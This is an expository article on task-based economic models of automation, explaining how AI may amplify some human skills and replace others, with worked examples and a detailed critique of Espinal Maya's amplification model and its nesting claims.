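# Task-based models of automation in which AI amplifies some human skills and replaces others

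## What is a task-based model, and what does it mean for AI to amplify a skill?

A task-based model is an economic model in which firms produce goods and services by completing many separate tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine can do it at the lowest cost. A task is a unit of work that produces output, such as welding a joint, drafting a letter, or checking an invoice. Economists use these models to study how new technology affects jobs and pay, because machines often take over some of the tasks in an occupation while people still do the rest.

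Most of these models treat machines as replacements for people, with each task done by one or the other. Some recent models add amplification, in which AI makes people more productive at tasks they still do. A skill is the capacity to perform certain tasks, and each worker has several. If AI amplifies one skill and replaces another, an hour spent using the amplified skill may come to add more to output than an hour spent using the other, and employers may pay more for it. A skill's premium is the amount by which its pay exceeds another skill's.

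### Marginal product and pay

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with all other inputs held fixed. A hypothetical firm, for example, surveys houses and sells each survey for 200 dollars.

| Surveyors | Surveys a week | Added by the last surveyor | Value of that addition (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 1,200 |
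| 4 | 28 | 4 | 800 |

Each additional surveyor adds less because they all share one office and one van. At a weekly wage of 1,000 dollars, the firm gains by hiring a third surveyor, who brings in 1,200 dollars, but would lose by hiring a fourth, who brings in 800. If the going wage were well below what one more surveyor adds, firms would want more surveyors than there are and would bid the wage up. If it were above, firms would let some go, and people looking for work would accept lower wages. Where firms can vary hours in small steps, the wage stops changing when it equals the value of the marginal product.

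Three surveyors average eight surveys each, worth 1,600 dollars, but nothing in this process raises the wage to that figure. In a competitive market, pay matches the marginal product, which is the value the last hour of work adds. An employer with few rivals can pay less.

### Why economists moved from types of labour to tasks

Earlier work on technology and pay divided workers into a skilled and an unskilled type and let technology multiply everything that a type did. Write $H$ and $L$ for the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, $w_H$ and $w_L$ for their wages, and $A_H$ and $A_L$ for the multipliers. The skill premium then changes by

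$$d\ln\frac{w_H}{w_L} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,d\ln\frac{H}{L} + \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\,d\ln\frac{A_H}{A_L},$$

where $d\ln$ stands for a small proportional change and $\sigma$ measures how readily firms replace one type of worker with the other. More graduates lower the premium. Technology that favours graduates raises it, provided $\sigma$ is above 1. The economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy put $\sigma$ at about 1.4, and with that value the equation tracks the American college premium fairly well.

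Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, calculated how fast productivity would have had to grow for the model to explain the rise in the premium between 1963 and 1987. With $\sigma$ at 1.4, the last coefficient is only 0.29, so each extra percent of relative productivity adds about 0.29 percent to the premium. The productivity of skilled workers would therefore have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year. That would have raised total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and machines do not explain, by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it actually grew by 1.2 percent. The model also implies that unskilled workers' real wages rise unless technology goes backwards, whereas in the United States they fell over four decades. Nor does it explain the disappearance of middling jobs in factories and offices.

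In a task-based model, a machine that does some tasks slightly more cheaply than people can shift relative wages a good deal while adding little to total output. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if automation cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent, as industrial robots do, productivity growth of 0.54 percent a year is enough to account for the same rise in the premium. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compared 500 groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. Automation and new tasks accounted for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in wages between groups, while proxies for technology that multiplies skilled labour accounted for a few percent at most. This is good evidence for the task approach in that period, but weaker evidence about amplification by AI, since the data end before language models came into use.

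Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the task-based model to a 1961 model by David Champernowne. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, machines, and economic growth*, built the idea into a theory of growth in which firms buy a machine only where wages are high enough to make it worthwhile, so adoption widens the productivity gap between countries. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, sorted tasks by what computers could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and nonroutine if nobody could write the rules down. By their estimate, the shift from routine to nonroutine tasks explains 60 percent of the rise in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Their examples of nonroutine work include driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. Machines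 now do both, which is one reason the distinction is a poor guide to AI. In 2011 Daron Acemoglu and David Autor arranged tasks from simple to complex and spread workers of low, middle and high skill across them. This let them separate automation from technology that makes one type of worker more productive. In Zeira's model, labour's share of income sinks towards zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, added new tasks for people to do, so the economy can settle on a path where automation and new tasks keep pace with each other.

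### The task production equation

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo give the general form that most current work starts from. The quantity produced of a task $x$ is

$$y(x) = A_k\,\psi_k(x)\,k(x) + \sum_g A_g\,\psi_g(x)\,\ell_g(x).$$

- $k(x)$ is the capital, such as machines or software, at work on task $x$.
- $\ell_g(x)$ is the labour that group $g$ puts into the task. A group is a set of workers with similar skills, and $\sum_g$ adds up over all groups.
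- $\psi_k(x)$ and $\psi_g(x)$ are the productivities of capital and of group $g$ at this particular task. Where no machine can yet do the task, $\psi_k(x)$ is zero.
- $A_k$ and $A_g$ are multipliers that apply equally in every task. They are the only kind of technology that the older model had.

A unit of capital costs one unit of the final good, whose price is 1. Producing one unit of the task therefore costs $1/(A_k\psi_k(x))$ with capital and $w_g/(A_g\psi_g(x))$ with group $g$, where $w_g$ is the group's wage. Competition drives the price of the task down to the smallest of these costs,

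$$p(x) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{A_k\psi_k(x)},\ \frac{w_g}{A_g\psi_g(x)}\ \text{for every } g\right\},$$

and the task goes to the producer with that smallest cost.

The cheapest producer need not be the best one. Consider an invented law firm with two tasks.

| | Letters an hour | Cost per letter (dollars) | Contract clauses an hour | Cost per clause (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lawyer, 60 dollars an hour | 10 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
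| Junior lawyer, 24 dollars an hour | 6 | 4 | 1 | 24 |

Seniors are faster at both tasks, but juniors write the letters because tasks are assigned by comparative advantage, which is how productive one group is relative to another in a given task. Seniors are 1.7 times as productive as juniors at letters and 5 times as productive at clauses. They earn 2.5 times as much, so they do the tasks in which they are more than 2.5 times as productive, and juniors do the rest. If software becomes available that can write a letter for 1 dollar but cannot draft clauses, capital takes over the letters and seniors still draft the clauses. The example takes wages as given. In the full model, wages adjust until every group has work, so wages and the assignment of tasks are determined together. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that comparative advantage is strict, meaning that ties between producers are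 too rare to matter.

The plus signs in the equation reflect a strong assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a single task, meaning each can replace the other at a fixed rate. They are not perfect substitutes across the whole economy, because each specialises in different tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that some work needs a person and a tool together, and they note that their results hold as long as the tool's share in the task is small. This condition is more plausible for a hammer than for an AI system that a worker consults all day.

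### Complements and substitutes

Completed tasks still have to add up to a product. In the same model they do so through

$$y = \left(\frac{1}{M}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \big(M\,y(x)\big)^{\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}}dx\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}},$$

where $y$ is final output, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all tasks, $M$ is the size of that set and the integral adds up over it. The important symbol is $\lambda$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When the price of one task falls by 1 percent relative to the others, firms use about $\lambda$ percent more of it relative to the others.

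In a restaurant, cooking and serving are complements, with $\lambda$ below 1. If the kitchen cooks twice as many meals with no more waiters, food goes cold on the counter. For a shopkeeper trying to reach customers, leaflets and online advertising are substitutes, with $\lambda$ above 1. If online advertising gets cheaper, the shopkeeper will move much of the leaflet money to it. Suppose the price of one small task halves while total output stays the same. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, firms use 41 percent more of the task and spend 29 percent less on it. With $\lambda$ at 2, they use four times as much and spend twice as much.

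Economists do not agree on the value of the elasticity $\lambda$. Acemoglu and colleagues set it between 0 and 1. In his lecture slides for MIT graduate students, *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)*, Autor (2026) allows any positive value; at exactly 1, spending on each task is a constant share of the total. Nakamura and Zeira need an elasticity above 1 because firms in their model would otherwise not use newly invented tasks. Any doubt about choosing a low $\lambda$ therefore also applies to wage results that depend on it.

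Substitution between tasks also differs from substitution between people and machines. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) describe self-checkout machines as substitutes for cashiers, and autopilots as complements to pilots. A task model would divide the pilot's work into separate tasks. The autopilot replaces the pilot at holding a course, and holding a course complements the decisions the pilot still makes.

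### Automation, amplification and three separate questions

Automation means that machines take over tasks that people used to perform. In the equation, $\psi_k(x)$ rises from zero to a positive number for some tasks, and using capital for those tasks costs less than using labour. If the machine works but costs more than the worker, no firm adopts it.

Amplification, which many papers call augmentation, means that AI raises the productivity of a human input in tasks that people still perform. In the standard equation, the closest equivalent is a rise in $\psi_g(x)$ for tasks that group $g$ already does. In *Tasks At Work*, the discussion paper that preceded their chapter, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the example of a lighter and sturdier hammer, which helps only with carpentry. A rise in $A_g$ would help a group in every task. They find few realistic cases of this, and their best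 candidate is a device that improves the sight of visually impaired workers. A writing assistant that speeds up reports but doesn't help with sales calls is closer to the hammer.

People who say that AI makes a skill "more valuable" may mean that a worker produces more, that the skill's marginal product rises relative to another's, or that the skill's pay rises. These do not always happen together.

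If AI now writes the invented surveyors' reports but every survey still needs a visit in the firm's one van, one surveyor might complete 20 surveys a week, two 26 and three 29. Output per head for the team of three would rise from 8 to nearly 10. But the third surveyor would add 3 surveys instead of 6, so his marginal product would halve. An experiment that measured output per worker would show a clear gain from AI but would not show the fall in marginal product.

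Relative marginal products can also move without any amplification. In the model of Autor and colleagues, output is

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta},$$

where $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is nonroutine labour and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Set $\beta$ at one half, keep both kinds of labour fixed, and let computers raise total routine input fourfold. The marginal product of nonroutine labour doubles and that of routine labour halves, so their ratio rises by a factor of four. Nobody has become better at anything. Routine input has simply become plentiful, and nonroutine work has become scarce beside it. A rising premium is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that AI amplifies the skill that earns it.

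AI can make one skill better paid relative to another while lowering the pay for both. Suppose an hour of drafting and an hour of judgement each add 30 dollars to output, and that after AI arrives they add 20 and 27. Judgement now earns 7 dollars more than drafting, but both earn less than before. Employers usually pay a worker a single wage rather than paying for each skill, so economists have to infer the price of each skill by comparing people who hold them in different proportions. Even for a whole group of workers, Acemoglu and colleagues warn against assuming that a technology will raise wages because it makes people more productive in some of their tasks. Their wages can fall if firms want little more of a task when it becomes cheaper.

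## How can AI make one skill's marginal product exceed another's?

In the task production equation, productivity belongs to a group of workers at a task, and each group earns one wage. To compare two skills that the same person holds, a model has to treat the skills themselves as inputs. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Augmented Human Capital*, does this by splitting human capital, the economist's name for everything in a worker that adds to output, into three parts:

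- Physical-manual skill, $H^P$, covers coordination, endurance and keen senses. Generative AI leaves it largely alone.
- Routine-cognitive skill, $H^C$, covers following rules, processing data, matching patterns and recalling facts. AI substitutes for it.
- Augmentable-cognitive skill, $H^A$, covers judgement in context, creative synthesis, strategic reasoning and complex communication. AI amplifies it.

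Autor and colleagues divided tasks into routine and nonroutine, and argued that computers complement nonroutine problem-solving and communication. Espinal Maya starts from this division and splits nonroutine mental work again, because language models can now do a good part of it unaided.

These definitions settle in advance which skills AI favours, so the split is useful only if someone can tell the two kinds of mental skill apart in real jobs. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, had a language model score 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, the American database of occupations. The model scored each task separately for how much AI could help a person do it and how far AI could replace the person, so a task can score high on both. The paper then compared eleven indices of how AI bears on occupations. A common factor, the relevance of AI to mental work in general,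 accounted for 62 percent of the variation between occupations. A second factor, which separates amplification from replacement, accounted for 15 percent, so the distinction is visible in the data but faint. The distinction also depends on which model does the scoring. On a small set of tasks, the amplification scores of two Claude models had a correlation of 0.77, but those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of only 0.41.

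### The production function

Let $D$ be the stock of AI that a firm uses. The amplification function $\phi(D)$ equals 1 when $D$ is zero, rises with $D$, rises by less with each further unit, and never passes an upper limit $\bar\phi$. Espinal Maya suggests the form

$$\phi(D) = 1 + (\bar\phi - 1)\left(1 - e^{-rD}\right),$$

where $r$ sets how quickly the multiplier approaches its limit. With a limit of 2 and a rate of 1, the first unit of AI takes $\phi$ from 1 to 1.63, and three units take it to 1.95.

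The two mental skills then combine into a single quantity,

$$S = H^C + \phi(D)\cdot D\cdot H^A,$$

which Espinal Maya calls software. The name comes from Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, who argue that all production needs a physical action and a set of instructions for it. In their usage, software means any source of instructions, including a human brain. Hardware, $X$, is whatever performs the action. In Espinal Maya's version it consists of physical skill and robots. Leaving aside ordinary capital, which enters separately, output is

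$$Y = F(X, S),$$

where the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software, $\sigma_F$, is below 1, so the two are complements.

Write $F_S$ for the extra output from one more unit of software. One more unit of routine skill adds one unit of software, so its marginal product is $F_S$. One more unit of augmentable skill adds $\phi(D)\cdot D$ units, so its marginal product is $F_S\cdot\phi(D)\cdot D$. Divide the second by the first, and $F_S$ cancels:

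$$\frac{\partial Y/\partial H^A}{\partial Y/\partial H^C} = \phi(D)\cdot D.$$

According to Proposition 1 of *Augmented Human Capital*, an extra unit of augmentable skill adds more to a firm's output than an extra unit of routine skill whenever the firm has any AI ($D > 0$).

### The proposition holds only above a threshold

The multiplier $\phi(D)$ is at least 1, but $D$ can be any positive number, however small. With a limit of 2 and a rate of 1, the ratio behaves as follows.

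| AI stock $D$ | Multiplier $\phi(D)$ | Ratio of marginal products $\phi(D)\cdot D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 0.67 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 3.73 |

Below about 0.67 units of AI, routine skill has the higher marginal product, so the proposition is false as Espinal Maya states it. Other values of the limit and the rate move this threshold, but it stays between $1/\bar\phi$ and 1 because $\phi$ lies between 1 and $\bar\phi$. Once a firm has a full unit of AI, augmentable skill has the higher marginal product even if $\phi$ has barely risen above 1.

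The problem is worse at the top of the table, where a firm without AI gets nothing from augmentable skill. This implies that before AI arrived, judgement and strategy added nothing to anyone's output. Setting $\phi(0)$ to 1 would preserve the skill's ordinary productivity if the formula didn't also multiply by $D$, which is zero without AI. Espinal Maya uses the case of $D$ near zero to explain why workers in informal firms earn no premium for augmentable skill, but the formula implies the much stronger claim that their judgement is worthless to their employers.

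This is unlikely to be a typo, because *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) repeats the function with $D$ in the same place. Removing that $D$ would give $S = H^C + \phi(D)\cdot H^A$. The ratio of marginal products would then be $\phi(D)$, which is 1 without AI and above 1 with any amount of it, and Proposition 1 would be true. This version also better fits both papers' description of $\phi$ as the multiplier on augmentable skill.

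The separate $D$ also makes the threshold depend on how one counts AI. Suppose a firm has 50 software licences. If they are counted in hundreds, $D$ is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.70, so routine skill has the higher marginal product. If they are counted singly and the rate $r$ is converted to match, $\phi$ stays at 1.39 but the ratio becomes 70, even though nothing about the firm has changed. The formula needs a conversion factor in front of $D$. Espinal Maya leaves it out, which sets it to 1. This implicitly measures AI in units of the quantity that, before any amplification, lets one unit of augmentable skill produce as much software as one unit of routine skill. Neither paper says how to find that quantity. The Colombian wage estimates use an index with no natural unit in place of $D$, so they cannot show which side of the threshold a firm is on.

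### A higher relative marginal product can go with a lower absolute one

Whether either skill gains in absolute terms depends on $F_S$, which changes as AI adds software. A constructed example shows how. Let output be

$$Y = \frac{2XS}{X+S},$$

a production function in which hardware and software have an elasticity of substitution of one half. Fix hardware at 1, give the economy one unit of each mental skill, and write $m$ for $\phi(D)\cdot D$. Software is then $1+m$, and the marginal product of routine skill is $2/(2+m)^2$. That of augmentable skill is $m$ times as large. A unit of physical skill counts as a unit of hardware.

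| $m$ | Output | Routine skill | Augmentable skill | Physical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.62 |

The last three columns give marginal products. The marginal product of augmentable skill rises relative to that of routine skill, from twice as high at $m=2$ to eight times as high at $m=8$. But its absolute value peaks at $m=2$ and then falls by more than a third, because hardware has become scarce, much as the single van did for the surveyors, and further instructions add little output. Someone with one unit of each mental skill, paid the marginal product of both, would earn 0.50 at the start, 0.44 at $m=1$ and 0.18 at $m=8$, while output nearly doubles.

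Physical skill, which AI neither replaces nor amplifies, does best in the hardware and software model. This follows from $\sigma_F$ being below 1, as long as hardware stays fixed. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) has the same ordering, but instead assumes that AI complements manual work more than mental work, so the pay of mental work falls relative to that of manual work as AI spreads.

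How soon the peak comes depends on that elasticity. Raise $m$ by 1 percent. Each unit of augmentable skill now yields 1 percent more software, which raises its marginal product by 1 percent. But total software also grows, by $a$ percent, where $a$ is the fraction of software that comes from augmentable skill, and this lowers $F_S$ by $a\,s_X/\sigma_F$ percent, where $s_X$ is hardware's share of income. The skill's own marginal product therefore rises only while

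$$a\, s_X < \sigma_F.$$

At $m=2$ in the example, augmentable skill's share of software, $a$, is two thirds and hardware's share of income, $s_X$, is three quarters. Their product is one half, which equals the elasticity. Espinal Maya does not derive this condition, but it follows from the function. As AI grows without limit and hardware does not, both shares approach 1, so with any elasticity below 1 the amplified skill's marginal product must eventually fall in absolute terms.

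The peak may take a very long time to arrive. Growiec and colleagues put the elasticity between hardware and software at 0.83 for the United States. With that value in the same example, the peak moves from $m=2$ to roughly $m=3{,}000$. At $m=8$, augmentable skill adds 0.93 to output instead of 0.16, and the person with one unit of each mental skill earns 1.04, about twice as much as at the start, whereas an elasticity of one half lowers that person's pay. There is little evidence for the higher figure. Growiec and colleagues found no earlier estimates to draw on, and chose their parameters so that the model would roughly match average growth, labour's share of income, and the gap between mental and manual pay from 1968 to 2019.

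If hardware grew as much as software, to 3 units at $m=2$, routine skill would again add 0.50 and augmentable skill would add 1.00, so nobody would lose. In the American data of Growiec and colleagues, software grew by 3.5 percent a year and hardware by 1.8 percent, which suggests that hardware has been falling behind. However, 1.5 points of the software figure are an assumed rate of technical progress, and without them the two grew at nearly the same pace. A second calculation, which uses West German data on how the content of jobs changed over time, gives a clearer gap. Software grew by 3.9 percent a year and hardware by 0.7 percent, and only 0.7 points of the software figure are assumed.

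The marginal products in the table may also differ from pay because firms may have to pay for AI. At $m=2$, hardware earns 1.125, routine skill 0.125 and augmentable skill 0.25. These add up to 1.5, which is all of output, so nothing is left to pay for AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* specifies constant returns to scale, so doubling hardware and software doubles output, and paying each its marginal product always uses up all of output. AI has a marginal product too, since more $D$ means more software. If its suppliers charge for it, some other input has to receive less than its marginal product, most likely the skill that works alongside AI. The figures for augmentable skill therefore represent its pay when AI is free to the firm, and may overstate its pay when the firm has to buy AI.

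### AI does no routine work in this model

AI is by definition a substitute for routine-cognitive skill, but in the formula for $S$, $D$ appears only as a multiplier of $H^A$. An insurance office with many clerks but no augmentable skill could install any amount of AI and process no more claims, because AI never handles a claim by itself. In the example, the marginal product of routine skill falls only because amplified judgement makes software abundant relative to a fixed amount of hardware, and it does not fall if hardware grows as fast as software.

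Most related models let the machine do mental work directly. Autor and colleagues defined routine input as labour plus computer capital. Growiec and colleagues write software as $H + \Psi$, where $H$ is human mental work and $\Psi$ is the work of computer programs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which studies growth under the risk that AI destroys humanity, uses the same sum for the period after AI can do every mental task. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) has several stages. In the first, AI is a tool that people use, and human and AI input are complements. Later, AI can do some essential tasks alone, and finally it can do all of them. Espinal Maya's formula resembles the first stage, except that only one kind of mental skill can use the tool.

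To add the missing channel to the example, suppose AI also does two units of routine work on its own, so that $S = H^C + 2 + m\cdot H^A$. At $m=2$, software rises from 3 units to 5. The marginal product of routine skill falls from 0.125 to 0.056, and that of augmentable skill falls from 0.25 to 0.11, but the ratio between them is still 2. In this framework, automating routine work lowers the marginal products of both kinds of mental skill without changing their ratio.

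### Two mental skills that can replace each other

The ratio stays the same because the model adds $H^C$ and $H^A$ together, which makes them perfect substitutes at a rate of $m$ units of routine skill to one of augmentable skill. This assumption makes the model simple to use. The relative marginal product depends only on $D$, so an economist can predict it without knowing how much hardware there is or how many people hold each skill. Espinal Maya relies on this to get from Proposition 1 to a wage equation in which the return to each skill varies only with AI adoption. The assumption also leads to some odd predictions. The premium for judgement would not shrink even if every school in the country taught it, and a company could do without judgement entirely by hiring enough clerks.

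It also fixes the direction of the effect. Suppose that software combined the two skills with a finite elasticity of substitution $\varepsilon$, with equal weights on $H^C$ and $m\cdot H^A$. The ratio of marginal products would be

$$m^{\frac{\varepsilon-1}{\varepsilon}}\left(\frac{H^C}{H^A}\right)^{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}},$$

which has the same form as the older equation for the wages of skilled and unskilled workers. Take equal amounts of the two skills and let $m$ be 4. With perfect substitutes the ratio is 4. With $\varepsilon$ at 2 it is 2, and with $\varepsilon$ at 1 it is 1, so the premium vanishes. With $\varepsilon$ at one half, the two skills are complements and the ratio is 0.25: amplifying judgement makes routine skill the better paid of the two.

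Growiec and colleagues justify perfect substitution between people and machines by arguing that identical instructions for a task should produce identical results, whether they come from a person or a program. This argument does not extend to judgement and rule-following, because they produce different instructions. Even for people and programs, Growiec and colleagues drop perfect substitution in their calculations for the United States and set the elasticity at 0.36. They also point out that people and machines are complements in a two-step task when a computer can do only the first step. Much office work has the same two-step structure. For example, an auditor needs the entries in a company's accounts checked before deciding whether the accounts are honest, and better judgement cannot replace that checking.

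## Does the model reduce to the standard framework when amplification is absent?

Espinal Maya writes that the amplification model extends earlier work and reduces to the task-based framework of *The Race between Man and Machine* when $\phi = 1$. If setting $\phi = 1$ yields that framework exactly, then in economists' terms the amplification model nests it, and any difference between the two models' predictions must come from amplification. Otherwise, a difference could come from another assumption, such as perfect substitution between the two mental skills.

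The task-based model does nest the older model of skilled and unskilled labour. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the wage of group $g$ is

$$w_g = \left(\frac{y}{\ell_g}\right)^{1/\lambda} A_g^{\,1-1/\lambda}\;\Gamma_g^{\,1/\lambda},$$

where $\ell_g$ is the group's total labour and $\Gamma_g$ is its task share, the productivity-weighted share of all tasks assigned to it. Suppose that only one group, or only capital, is able to do each task. Task shares are then fixed, and dividing the skilled wage by the unskilled one gives the older equation for the skill premium, with $\lambda$ in place of $\sigma$. Under fixed task shares, better machines always raise unskilled wages. If a task-based model predicts that they fall, the reason must be that machines have taken over tasks.

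### Setting the multiplier to 1

Put $\phi = 1$ into Espinal Maya's formula for software, and it becomes

$$S = H^C + D\cdot H^A.$$

This expression contains no set of tasks and does not determine whether a person or a machine does a given piece of work. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, tasks lie along a line, machines can do those below a certain point, and automation moves that point up. Espinal Maya's function has no such point. Robots can replace manual workers in the hardware term, but AI does no mental work on its own.

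Amplification also remains in what is supposed to be the case without it. The ratio of the two skills' marginal products is now $D$, so a firm that goes from four units of AI to eight doubles the relative marginal product of augmentable skill. The other way to get $\phi = 1$ is to set $D$ to zero, but augmentable skill is then worthless.

Removing the separate $D$ makes Proposition 1 true but solves only part of the problem. With $\phi = 1$, software becomes $H^C + H^A$, so the two mental skills are equally productive, but AI no longer appears in the production function. In the standard framework, AI can still take over tasks even when it amplifies no one's skills.

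A weaker form of the claim can be defended. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that total output in their economy can be written as a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, and Espinal Maya's $F$ also has a constant elasticity. The two functions could therefore coincide if there were one group of manual workers, one group of mental workers and a fixed assignment of tasks. But Espinal Maya's weights are constants, while the weights in Acemoglu and colleagues' function are task shares, which change whenever machines take over work or wages shift. The two functions would therefore stop matching once AI took over a task.

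### The hardware–software model

Espinal Maya's production function does not nest the hardware–software model, although Espinal Maya writes that it does. In the version of that model that Growiec and colleagues use, software is human mental work $H$ plus digital software $\Psi$, so an economy without people still has $\Psi$ units of software. For any choice of $\phi$, Espinal Maya's function gives such an economy no software, however much AI it has, because $D$ multiplies $H^A$, which is zero without people.

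It comes closer if digital software is left out. Removing the separate $D$, setting $\phi$ and $\Psi$ to 1 and 0, and counting ordinary capital as hardware gives the hardware–software model for an economy in which people do all the mental work. Growiec and colleagues list this as a special case of their framework, in which machines replace manual workers and complement mental ones. If physical labour is also set to zero, so that machines do all the physical work, the framework becomes Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, with output $F(K, H)$, where $K$ is physical capital. Their list of special cases does not include the task-based model, so even a reduction to their framework would not show that Espinal Maya's model contains the task-based one.

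The difference matters most for long-run growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the two sources of software down as

$$H = A\,h\,N, \qquad \Psi = A\,\psi\,\chi K,$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $h$ is average human capital, $N$ is population, $\psi$ is the efficiency of algorithms and $\chi K$ is computing power. Computing power per person can grow without limit. If programs can replace people in all mental work, software eventually grows in line with computing power, and output can keep growing without any further improvement in technology. If some mental work still needs people, they become the bottleneck.

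When Espinal Maya's function includes the separate $D$, software grows without limit as AI accumulates, provided that somebody has some augmentable skill. If that term is removed, software can never exceed $H^C + \bar\phi H^A$, so people remain the bottleneck. Correcting Proposition 1 therefore also reverses the model's implication for growth, which can't be seen from either reduction to an older model.

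### The ordinary wage equation

A third claim of nesting concerns the equation that economists most often use to explain differences in pay. The economist Jacob Mincer related the logarithm of a worker's wage to schooling and experience:

$$\ln w = \alpha + \rho\,s + \gamma_1 e + \gamma_2 e^2 + \varepsilon.$$

Here $s$ is years of schooling, $e$ is years of experience and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else. The squared term lets pay rise quickly early in a career and then level off. In Espinal Maya's Colombian data, $\rho$ is 0.111, so each extra year of schooling goes with about 12 percent more pay.

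Espinal Maya's augmented equation adds skills and AI:

$$\ln w = \alpha + \beta_1 H^A + \beta_2 H^A \ln D + \beta_3 H^C \ln D + \gamma X + \dots,$$

where $X$ holds schooling, experience and other characteristics, and the dots stand for differences between sectors and years and for the error. The model predicts that $\beta_2$ is positive and $\beta_3$ negative. According to Espinal Maya, the ordinary Mincer equation is the special case in which $D = 0$ in every sector.

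But zero has no logarithm, and $\ln D$ falls without limit as $D$ approaches zero. To illustrate, we can set $\beta_2$ to 0.05 and $\beta_3$ to −0.05 and compare pay with pay at $D = 1$.

| AI stock $D$ | Pay effect of one unit of $H^A$ | Pay effect of one unit of $H^C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 0.01 | −21% | +26% |
| 0.000001 | −50% | +100% |

As the amount of AI, $D$, approaches zero, the pay of people with judgement approaches zero and the pay of people with routine skill grows without limit. The terms with $\ln D$ disappear only at $D = 1$, and the unit of AI is arbitrary. Even at $D = 1$, the term $\beta_1 H^A$ remains, and Mincer's equation has no such term.

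This also undermines Espinal Maya's explanation for the missing premium in informal firms, which have almost no AI. In the equation as written, the interaction between skill and AI is largest in absolute size at those firms.

The same separate $D$ causes the problem, because it adds $\ln D$ to the logarithm of augmentable skill's marginal product. Without it, the term would be $\ln\phi(D)$, which is zero when there is no AI. The wage equation would then reduce to Mincer's plus a measure of augmentable skill, and also setting $\beta_1$ to zero would remove that measure.

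The published estimates avoid the problem because they use a standardised index in place of $\ln D$. Standardising subtracts the average, so a zero in the regression means average AI adoption, not an absence of AI. The full regression does nest the ordinary Mincer equation, which the results obtain by omitting skills and AI, equivalent to setting their coefficients to zero. When Espinal Maya adds the two skill measures but not yet AI, the coefficient on schooling falls from 0.111 to 0.077. Part of the apparent return to schooling therefore reflects the kinds of occupation that educated people enter, whether or not AI is involved.

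### A version that does nest the standard model

A model with the property that Espinal Maya wants is easy to build from the task production equation. The construction here is not taken from a paper. Treat each of the three skills as a separate kind of labour, so that an hour of work uses one skill at a time, and set the general multipliers to 1. Then multiply the productivity of augmentable skill by $\phi(D)$:

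$$y(x) = \psi_k(x)k(x) + \psi_P(x)\ell_P(x) + \psi_C(x)\ell_C(x) + \phi(D)\,\psi_A(x)\ell_A(x).$$

AI now enters the model in two places. AI that can do a task unaided is part of the capital $k(x)$ and competes with people for the task. AI that people use as a tool is part of $D$ and makes them more productive. When $\phi$ equals 1, the second role disappears and the equation is exactly the standard one for three groups of workers, in which AI can still automate tasks. If firms have to pay for $D$, that cost disappears too, because they would not buy a tool that has no effect.

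Amplification and replacement can have opposite effects on who does a task. Suppose an analyst earns $60 an hour and writes two reports an hour, so each report costs $30. If AI alone can write one for $25, the firm automates the reports. But if AI also raises the analyst's output by half, the analyst's reports cost $20 each, and the analyst keeps the work until AI alone can do it for less.

Suppose next that augmentable and routine skill each have their own tasks, which the other can't do. The wage formula then gives

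$$\frac{w_A}{w_C} = \phi^{\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}}\left(\frac{\Gamma_A\,\ell_C}{\Gamma_C\,\ell_A}\right)^{\frac{1}{\lambda}},$$

with task shares measured at the productivities that people have without AI. Amplification appears only in the first factor and automation only in the second, so their effects can be told apart. Start with equal amounts of labour and equal task shares. Then let AI take over half of the routine tasks, or double the productivity of augmentable skill, or do both.

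| | $w_A/w_C$ when $\lambda = 0.5$ | $w_A/w_C$ when $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 |
| Automation only | 4 | 1.41 |
| Amplification only | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

When tasks are complements, automation produces the whole premium and amplification halves it. When tasks are substitutes, automation and amplification contribute equally. The last row is the same in both columns because both changes are doublings, so an economist could not tell from the final premium alone how much of it came from amplification.

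As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the second factor approaches 1 and the ratio approaches $\phi$, as in the corrected version of Espinal Maya's model, where the two skills are perfect substitutes.

### What an endogenous multiplier adds

The standard framework can already represent a fixed amount of amplification. For any given amount of AI, $\phi(D)$ is a constant, so an economist could multiply $\psi_A(x)$ by it, call the result the new productivity of augmentable skill, and use the standard model. Output, wages and the assignment of tasks would be the same.

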